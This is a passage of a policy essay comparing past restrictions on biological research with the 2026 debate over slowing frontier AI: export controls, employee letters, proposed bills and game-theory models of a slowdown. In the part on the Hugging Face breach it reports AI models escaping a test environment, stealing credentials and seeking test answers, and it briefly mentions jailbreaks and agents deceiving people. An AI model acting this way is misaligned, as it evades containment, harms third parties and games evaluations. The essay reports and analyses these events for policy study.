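Restrictions last when nobody with influence wants to remove them. Hardly anyone wants to clone a child, for example, so bans on reproductive cloning face little opposition. A rule can also survive because those it binds have come to like it, as Biogen did with Cambridge's rules.

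The American bar on funding gain-of-function research depends on the executive branch, and a future president could reverse it as quickly as Obama reversed Bush's policy. But Obama had the support of patients, universities and several states. A president who wanted to resume funding would have few such allies, and might be blamed for the next laboratory accident. The bar could therefore outlast the administration that imposed it, even without a law.

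### How much eight cases can support

British embryo research shows that moral objections don't always lead to prohibition, and gain-of-function research shows that purely practical objections can lead to a funding bar. These examples are enough to disprove a rule that allows no exceptions, but the eight cases can't show how often either outcome occurs.

Eight cases are also too few to identify the factor that matters most. Suppose that four of the eight fields ended in prohibition and four did not, and that a factor was present in four fields purely by chance. It would match the outcomes perfectly, in one direction or the other, about 3 percent of the time. If the seven possible factors in the table were all irrelevant and independent of one another, at least one would match perfectly about 18 percent of the time. None does, even though filling in the cells left some room for judgment. Some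 factors may still matter in combination, but eight cases are too few to test many combinations.

Splitting the rows by country would produce more cases, but many would share the same announcements and so would not be independent. Adding fields in which nothing dramatic happened would be more useful. Peterson remarks that in most sciences a discussion like the one about Berg's experiment would have led to peer pressure to be careful, and nobody would have suggested a halt. If so, a scientist's warning most often leads to a change in laboratory practice that nobody outside the field hears about.

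## Frontier AI, 2023 to 2026: what its developers said and how governments responded

The US government forced two AI models off the market in June 2026. Three months later, the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slowdown, and President Trump refused. The table lists the main public statements and releases of 2026, with the US government action that followed each.

| Publicity | Official action | What officials cited | Legal force |
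|---|---|---|---|
| April: Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview from general release | 2 June: Trump's order on testing frontier models | Models' abilities, mainly in hacking | Voluntary for developers |
| June: Anthropic releases Fable 5 | 12 June: export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | National security; a reported way around Fable's safeguards | Binding; relaxed by 1 July |
| June: OpenAI prepares to release GPT-5.6 | June: officials press OpenAI to limit the release | The model's abilities | Pressure, without a published order |
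| 28 July: AI employees' letter on pacing | August: Senator Bernie Sanders asks three companies to pause | Incidents, the letter and the companies' own pledges | None |
| 12 September: Dario Amodei's essay | Mid-September: Trump and Speaker Mike Johnson reject a slowdown | Rivalry with China | None |
| The same essay and the earlier warnings | 23 September: Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence | The developers' words | Proposed only |

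### The warnings of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Elon Musk signed it, but the companies carried on. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

President Biden signed an order on AI safety on 30 October 2023, according to the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order made some government review of powerful models mandatory. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Whatever the warnings of 2023 had contributed to federal policy was therefore gone by January 2025. Another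 open letter in 2025 called for a moratorium on superintelligence and attracted over 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, but federal policy kept moving in the opposite direction.

### Mythos and the June order

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and let only selected organisations use it, so that they could secure their software first. The announcement was also a warning, because the company claimed a leap in hacking ability and gave this as its reason for restricting access. In June, an outside review by Epoch AI found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but a less certain gain in its ability to find them.

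The White House then drafted an order on testing such models. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had publicly compared the idea to an "FDA for AI", but the May draft already ruled out compulsory licensing. It would have let developers give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He feared that the policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The version he signed on 2 June shortened the access period to 30 days.

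Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government early access and work with it to select the first outside users. The order names no company or model and quotes no developer's warning. It refers only to "new national security considerations" that come with advanced abilities.

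Anthropic's announcement is still the best explanation for the order. The administration had spent more than a year removing AI rules, and the one it now added dealt almost entirely with the danger Anthropic had just described. The order also copied Anthropic's method of giving trusted partners access first. The Center for American Progress, too, says the process began with the April announcement. It is harder to say whether the publicity or the model's ability persuaded officials, since many of them probably learned what Mythos could do from Anthropic, which was withholding it.

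### The export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June. It had the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, with more safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone.

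In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The department did not publish its legal basis, but Rozenshtein thinks it relied on the Export Administration Regulations. Under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. The department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without public consultation.

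The legal difficulty is that Fable's users never received the model. They sent it requests over the internet, while its weights (the numbers that make up the model) stayed on Anthropic's servers. Export controls have not traditionally covered remote use of software, and in January the House had passed a bill to change that.

The order gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Sacks said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), the partner was Amazon, whose chief executive passed on a researcher's finding. Anthropic replied that the technique had turned up a few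 minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, nobody could release a new model.

In a newsletter, Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, lists two other explanations that circulated (Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*). One was that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. The other was Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, which wanted to use Anthropic's models without the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls, which gives the second explanation some support.

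But officials soon treated OpenAI similarly, though it had no such quarrel. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to users the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that officials had decided the model had abilities like those that led to the action against Anthropic. Fear of hacking therefore seems to have been the main cause, though bad feeling may help explain why Anthropic got an order and OpenAI got a request.

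Publicity had little to do with the timing. Amazon's finding reached the government privately, and officials had already tried to persuade Anthropic to hold the models back, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Days earlier, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside testers found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. The government exercised a blocking power almost at once, but without the testers or the protection, and nothing suggests that officials were acting on his essay.

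### What remained after 1 July

In late June the Commerce Department let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again, and on 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the remaining controls. Fable was available again by the next day. According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), Anthropic agreed in return to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is.

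The administration reportedly finished its voluntary testing framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only", because every developer now knows what can happen to a company that refuses. This describes the pressure on developers fairly, but they lack the published standard that an ordinary licensing law would give them, and the decision they could usually appeal.

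The June actions restricted who could use a finished model but did not stop any company from training a more powerful one, although Anthropic's foreign researchers briefly lost access to the models they were working on. This distinction matters for the later dispute because the developers went on to ask for limits on how fast they could build.

### The Hugging Face breach and the letter on pacing

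In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. The models found a previously unknown software flaw that let them reach the internet, then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face discovered and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible.

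On 28 July more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed for "pacing", their word for deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

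The open letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and it reached 1,376 within about a week. A columnist in the Deseret News noted that at least a quarter of the signatories were anonymous. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a tally from the first evening showing that about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. These were small minorities, but the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

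OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so it was not a protest against management. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. He had also discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Others soon dropped the letter's careful wording. The Deseret News columnist described it as a request to slow development until humans could be sure of controlling the models, and Sanders described it as a call for "a pause button". In August he wrote to Altman, Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asking them to pause AI development. In his letter, which thezvi reproduced in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he cited the Hugging Face breach, similar escapes reported by Anthropic and Meta, and the use of AI to create new viruses. He also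 quoted the companies' earlier promises to stop if a model became too dangerous. OpenAI, for example, had pledged in 2025 to "halt further development" at a "critical" level of capability until it had strong safeguards.

Sanders's letter is the first clear case here of an official using the developers' statements against them. He warned that if the developers did not act, he and his Senate colleagues would. That month, OpenAI said it would slow work on its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns, but no company agreed to a general pause.

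### Amodei's essay

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On 12 September Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for a slower pace. He warned that in six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought the Hugging Face breach could have been far worse.

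Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, agreed with him the same day, according to *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026). Altman later said progress would still be rapid, but "slower than it otherwise could be".

Amodei's proposals differed in who would have to agree to them. The simplest was for AI companies to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, with an office, a badge and a laptop. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and OpenAI followed. He also wanted leading companies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from democratic governments.

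ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) sets out three levels of agreement he suggested with China and other rivals. The easiest would be a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder. The hardest would be a "speed limit" on AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves. He compared this to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

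Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, followed the essay by asking the US government for a law that would require tests of frontier models and allow unsafe ones to be blocked. She also asked for a ban on selling the most advanced chips to China.

### Refusals from the White House and Meta

Trump rejected the idea within days. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters, and said he wanted to keep America's lead over China. He also denied there was much danger, calling the warnings a "hoax" during a phone call with Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump found it suspicious for an industry's leaders to ask for rules that could bankrupt them. On 22 September he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme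 to control" AI.

This conflicted less with the June actions than it seems to. In June the government had worried about who could use a model, and withdrawing one from foreigners did not stop the United States from building a better one, whereas a slowdown would affect the American lead. Trump pointed out in September that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and he had already used some of it to impose the export controls.

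Amodei responded to the argument about China by writing that slowing AI development from extremely fast to merely fast would sacrifice little strategic advantage and might greatly improve safety. His claim about strategic advantage depended on the size of the lead over China and how quickly China would close it, which neither he nor Trump could easily measure.

Sacks raised a different objection, writing that if the companies were frightened of their unreleased models, they should slow down by themselves and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hold back newer rivals. The usual reply is that a company that slows down alone will be overtaken by less careful ones. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thought recent events had weakened this reply. He believed the situation had become dangerous enough for a company to stop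 without waiting for the others, and that if one company stopped, it would be easier for the rest to do so. Altman partly accepted the point in September, when he said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation before dealing with safety.

The industry was also less united than it appeared on 12 September. Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), although Meta's chief scientist had signed the July letter. Huang dismissed the risks as overblown. Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated that he agreed with Amodei.

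### Congress before the midterm elections

Speaker Johnson said on 15 September that AI companies could regulate themselves, but that "we cannot have a moratorium" because the country would lose its edge over China. Amodei had not asked for a moratorium. Senate leaders were more open to a law but doubted they could hold a vote before the November elections. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Republican senators barely discussed the subject at their policy lunch that day.

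There was no shortage of proposals, and these four had sponsors from both parties:

| Sponsors | What the bill would do |
|---|---|
| Representatives Obernolte and Trahan | Make large developers publish their safety frameworks; override state laws on AI development for three years |
| Senators Hawley and Blumenthal | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers, including loss of control |
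| Representatives Lieu and Moran | Require a "kill switch" in powerful models; let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns |
| Senators Thune and Klobuchar | Details unpublished in mid-September; builds on an earlier bill about innovation and accountability |

The members disagreed about what a federal law should replace. Some Democrats and safety campaigners disliked the Obernolte and Trahan bill because it would suspend state rules. Senator Maria Cantwell opposed overriding the states with a weak federal standard, while Republicans such as Thom Tillis wanted the industry to design the rules first. Hawley said the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted to put "a little more process around it". His bill would therefore have put an existing practice into law, and the other bills went further.

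At the end of September, News From The States' *Dumbfounds us all* (2026) described only one action by Congress as plausible before the elections, a weak measure on the cost of the electricity AI uses. The warnings had persuaded many members to say something should be done, and polls showed voters were worried too, but neither party had settled on a plan.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

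On 23 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled a much stricter bill. The sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions of superintelligence, and a system would need to meet only one of them:

- It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or someone could easily modify it to do so.
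- It is capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

No person or company could develop or deploy such a system. The bill would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules in place. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it. The department could supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution. The sponsors compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

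The first definition is broader than the bill's title suggests. People usually use "superintelligence" for AI well beyond human ability, as Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) points out, and "artificial general intelligence" for a system that only equals human reasoning. The word "match" in the definition would extend the ban to artificial general intelligence. A court could plausibly decide that some existing models already qualify, depending on how many tasks make a "broad range".

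The bill also prohibits "precursor" characteristics, such as the ability to deceive humans, modify the system's own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Garekar writes that AI agents had already conspired to deceive people in the hacks of recent months. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs. But if read strictly, the bill could stop a good deal of current work.

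Sanders justified the bill with the developers' own words. He told reporters that "if the leaders acknowledge they are losing control", it would be irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. Several AI company employees endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, according to Fortune's *It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026). Amodei's essay probably gave the bill a larger audience, but it did not create the demand for it, since Sanders had already threatened Senate action in August.

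The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable agreement with China, praised the sponsors but declined to endorse the ban. Some people in the industry objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would require the new department to seek such an agreement, but the ban would take effect without one.

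### Laws in the states and abroad

Several binding laws on frontier AI predate the 2026 warnings. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Since August 2025, the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has required companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026.

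The warnings of 2026 cannot have produced any of these four laws. The warnings of 2023 may have contributed to the European rules on general-purpose models, which negotiators added while the pause letter was still in the news. But the European Commission had proposed the Act itself in 2021. All four laws let development continue, and none limits how quickly a company may improve its models.

In December 2025 Trump signed an order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The order does not itself cancel any state law. According to the law firm Baker Botts' *March 2026*, it directs federal agencies to take steps that could lead to lawsuits against state laws and conditions on federal money. The states therefore kept their rules, with some uncertainty about how long they would last.

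California took the clearest state action after Amodei's essay. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. The legislature had already passed the law, so the September warnings could at most have affected its timing. Four days later, Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, announced a plan to regulate AI. The Associated Press portrayed both governors as potential presidential candidates who wanted to show they took the issue seriously.

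Europe's most direct response to Mythos was to seek access to it. On 1 June, after concern in Brussels about what the model could do, the European Commission confirmed that it had reached an access agreement with Anthropic. The agreement placed no new duties on other companies.

### OpenAI and Anthropic on where to set a limit

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI laboratories agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would rise over time, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

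A limit of this kind needs a measurement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model predicts a text of *N* words one at a time and gives the *i*-th correct word a probability of *p*ᵢ, its perplexity is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ). A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower score. (In practice, models predict fragments of words.) Perplexity is attractive because anyone with access to two models can compare them on the same text.

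Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also argued that a limit based on perplexity would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by being rewarded for completing tasks. This training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay under the limit while its models became more dangerous.

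The exchange was more specific than anything in the July letter. About four months after asking for tools, the companies were disagreeing about one. But only two companies were involved, and they were discussing a voluntary agreement that neither had yet signed.

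## How far the precedents apply to frontier AI

The dispute over frontier AI began much as the one over recombinant DNA did, with leading researchers warning about their own work and asking for limits. But the US government paid for most recombinant DNA research and could attach conditions to its money. Private companies pay for frontier AI, and they compete with one another and with Chinese developers. The biological cases are therefore a poor guide to what research a government can easily stop, though they may still help predict when it would try to stop it.

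### Who pays and who profits

When Berg's group asked for a pause in 1974, nobody was selling anything made with recombinant DNA. AI companies already have customers and investors to answer to. In September 2026 analysts expected Anthropic to seek $100 billion from a share sale, according to Bradley Olson's *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (2026). The company went public in November, and the Associated Press called it the biggest IPO ever.

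Berg, who helped organize the Asilomar conference, wrote in 2008 that scientists at publicly funded institutions should respond to concerns early, because once corporate scientists dominate the research "it will simply be too late". *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) cites this warning as a reason not to copy Asilomar for AI.

Large profits do not rule out a halt to the most advanced work. Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, argues that Anthropic could remain extremely valuable by helping businesses use the models it already has. Many customers prefer smaller, cheaper models, and OpenAI cut the price of one of its own by 80 percent in July. Her argument is plausible for the industry as a whole, but a single company that stopped improving its models would risk losing customers to one that kept improving its own.

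In biology, the US government has restricted research mostly by refusing to fund it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes the July 2026 gain-of-function policy as a restriction of this kind. A similar rule for AI would stop some university grants but barely affect the leading companies. Officials could also refuse to buy a company's models, but private customers would keep paying. Even in stem-cell research, where much of the money that replaced federal funding came from donors, American output recovered within a few years.

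The budget rider on embryo editing stops private companies only because they need the FDA's permission for a trial. No federal law requires an AI developer to get permission before training a model, so Congress would have to create that requirement before it could use a similar rider to stop AI companies.

### Tools that reach private companies

Other tools do not depend on public money. The most detailed plan for using them is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone.

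| Tool | Existing example | Main difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing by statute | Britain's embryo research authority | Congress would have to pass a law and staff a regulator |
| Export controls | The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models | They limit foreign access more than training at home |
| Limits on computation used in training | Reporting thresholds in some AI laws | Better methods get more from the same computation |
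| Tracking and inspecting chips | Cameras and seals at nuclear sites | Many chips are already in use |
| Secrecy orders | The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 | Thousands of people already know the methods |
| Resident inspectors | Two federal inspectors at each US nuclear plant | Few people have the skills and no ties to the companies |

The draft treaty would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval for those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 AI chips outside a monitored facility. One H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and perhaps half that in practice. At the slower rate, 16 of them would need about two weeks to reach the approval threshold and four years to reach the ban, so a developer with a small hidden cluster could not quickly complete a prohibited training run.

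The upper limit is strict, at about a quarter of the computation used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. But a given amount of computation produces a better model every year, so the drafters would also prohibit research into more efficient training methods and chips. Such research would be much harder to police than a data centre. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) recommends the opposite approach, in which governments control specific decisions but not knowledge. Nuclear rules, for example, restrict enriching uranium but not studying its chemistry. For AI, the equivalent would be a rule about starting a large training run or releasing a model.

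### Testing in stages and finding a regulator

Biologists could study recombinant bacteria in containment and relax the rules as the results came in. That approach works only if people can correct their mistakes. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) warns that countries competing to build artificial general intelligence would be racing "to push a button we cannot un-push".

AI developers also test new models in closed environments, but in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of one. Unlike bacteria, models can search for weaknesses in their containment. Biologists could use strains too weak to survive outside the laboratory, whereas AI companies are trying to make their models more capable. In this respect frontier AI is closer to gain-of-function research, where a successful experiment produces the property that people fear.

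Staged tests can still measure some dangers, such as a model's skill at hacking or its knowledge of virology. It is harder to test whether people would keep control of a system much more capable than any they have handled. Companies could at least make their current models easier to study. Parmy Olson reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have hidden details of how their models process information, for competitive reasons.

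A regulator would also have to work quickly. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, cite an estimate that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months. The NIH took about thirty months to make its first major revision to the recombinant DNA guidelines. If the estimate holds, the tasks AI can complete would become about twenty times longer in the same period.

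The United States has officials who test models and can put pressure on companies, but no public body with the standing the NIH had among biologists in 1975. Much of the expertise is inside the companies. Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators with employee-like access could help, but Bradley Olson reports that sceptics object to the financial and personal ties between Anthropic and METR, a likely candidate. The NIH lost trust partly because it judged its own grants, and evaluators who depend on the companies for money or future jobs would invite the same suspicion. That is a good argument for having the government pay them, as it pays nuclear inspectors.

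### The case that societies can say no

Katja Grace, who wrote the 2015 case study of Asilomar, later argued that people do not inevitably build any technology that is valuable enough. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists technologies that societies have delayed over safety or ethics, including human cloning, germline editing, nuclear energy and geoengineering. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace concludes that economic pressure is weaker than people commonly think.

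Countries often became cautious without signing an agreement. Governments with very different cultures disapproved of editing babies' genes, for example, even though a country might have gained from it. Even clumsy regulation can slow a field down, and Grace thinks a delay of a few years would be worthwhile because researchers could use it to work on safety and public opinion could change.

The list shows that restraint is common, but some of its examples are better guides to AI than others. Human cloning offered little profit, and cloning rarely worked even in animals. Nuclear energy is a better comparison because it was valuable and worked, although both cost and fear held it back.

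Grace also guessed, while admitting to little evidence, that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would produce a decent slowdown. The events of 2026 partly tested this guess and showed some effect, though less than Grace expected. Several of those leaders said they were convinced, and OpenAI slowed work on one model, but by early December no company had agreed to a general pause.

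Scher and colleagues cite Asilomar more specifically, as evidence that scientists may accept prohibitions on research, especially when they face a new danger that they are not sure they can contain. The scientists at Asilomar did accept such prohibitions, but they expected to resume most of their work within months, and the guidelines prohibited only a few experiments. The treaty would halt the main line of work in AI, possibly for decades. Asilomar is therefore better evidence that researchers will accept narrow limits than that they would accept a halt like this. The drafters seem to recognise the difference, since they take most of their precedents from arms control and say that bans are not usually the best way to handle a dangerous technology.

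In an online discussion, Josh Thorsteinson gave several reasons why a voluntary pause would be harder for AI researchers than it was for the molecular biologists of 1975. The biologists were a small community, mostly in the United States, while AI researchers are numerous and spread around the world. The incentives in AI are far greater, and a useful pause would have to last much longer. The biologists' pause also did nothing to stop the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme.

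The point about numbers is weaker than it looks. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, but they quote the head of an Amazon laboratory who said he would trust fewer than 150 people to build a frontier model, about as many as attended Asilomar. The Soviet example is more troubling, because a secret programme matters much more if being first brings a decisive advantage.

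### The collective action problem

*Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety* (Fountain, 2026) describes the AI slowdown as a collective action problem, where nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does. Grace used simple games to show that the problem may be easier or harder than that, depending on how dangerous AI is.

Two players each have ten units of wealth and can build a powerful AI or hold back. Building costs one unit. A player who builds alone takes everything the other has, unless the AI destroys all they both own, which happens with probability *p*. Grace worked through examples in which *p* was 0, 0.5 and 1. The same rules give these average results for any *p*:

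| Your choice | If your rival holds back | If your rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | 9 − 20*p* | −1 − 10*p* |

Whatever the rival does, a player does better to build if the chance of disaster is below 45 percent and to hold back if it is above 90 percent. Between those figures, each player does best by copying the other, which is the situation Fountain describes. Players in that range mainly need proof that the other has stopped, because neither gains by cheating. Below 45 percent, an agreement also needs penalties.

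Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 percent, according to Scher and colleagues. That risk would still favour racing in this game, which treats extinction as no worse than losing everything to a rival. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 units instead of 10, building alone is no longer worthwhile once the risk passes about 8 percent. The numbers are invented, as Grace's were, but changing them shows how much the case for racing depends on what people think they would lose.

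Chinese officials have so far shown no interest in stopping. A foreign ministry spokesman answered the September statements by warning against "fear-mongering" (Xinhua, 2026, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*). Amodei's essay had also asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China, and Beijing dismissed it as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). On 2 December Gao Wen, who advises the Chinese government on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*).

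This reaction has an older precedent. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, seeing it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to one of the studies that Hatz (2025) reviews in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. The Chinese government can easily see a slowdown that comes with chip controls the same way.

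Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. But Abiri argues that a lead that disappears within months is not worth giving up safety rules for. This argument would fit testing rules that cause a few weeks' delay, but not a long American pause.

Developers in the United States would also struggle to agree. Meta and Nvidia opposed a coordinated slowdown. Rival companies that agree to limit their products may break competition law, a problem Berg's group never had. ABC News reports that Altman said OpenAI could address safety without waiting for an exemption.

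### Who sets the terms

Blue and Hogan object to Asilomar as a model even where it works. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute invited researchers and entrepreneurs to the same conference centre, where they produced 23 principles for AI. Blue and Hogan argue that such meetings let the people who build a technology decide which questions the public will debate. The organisers gave the wider public no say in the agenda, and several prominent critics of the industry were absent. They also argue that the focus on distant catastrophe drew attention away from surveillance, discrimination and other harms AI was already causing.

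At a meeting in 2000 to mark Asilomar's twenty-fifth anniversary, participants, including some of the original organisers, agreed that the conference's format no longer suited biotechnology, because opinion had polarised and scientists had commercial conflicts of interest.

The criticism fits the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic over how to measure AI progress, because the companies were discussing the terms of their own restraint. It fits the July letter less well, because the employees asked governments to act. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also found no consistent evidence that warnings of extinction distract people from present harms. Still, Blue and Hogan have a strong case for including outsiders. The residents of Cambridge mastered the technical questions about gene splicing in about six months, and their rules lasted longer than the federal ones.

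### Do the warnings serve the companies?

David Sacks and other critics describe the companies' requests for regulation as "regulatory capture", an attempt to turn the rules to their own advantage. A slowdown could keep the leading companies ahead, and safety standards could be too expensive for start-ups. *'개발 속도 조절' 주장하지만 속셈은 복잡한 美 AI기업들* (정, 2026), a Korean report that draws on the Wall Street Journal, adds that companies could save enormous sums on training while still earning money from existing products. Warning that a product is dangerously powerful can also advertise its power. Quartz wrote that Amodei's January essay on the risks of AI read partly as "a positioning statement".

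The investor Gavin Baker, who opposes concentrating control of AI in a few hands, thought Amodei was surely sincere but that his proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". The companies also took some risks by speaking out, since global markets dipped after the September statements. OpenAI said it would postpone its own share sale to focus on safety, though the New York Times had reported in June that the company was considering a delay because of its valuation.

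No company has slowed down, even though critics say a slowdown would save a lot of money. This is probably because slowing down would be profitable only if rivals did the same. The critics' explanation therefore depends on the same collective action problem that the companies cite.

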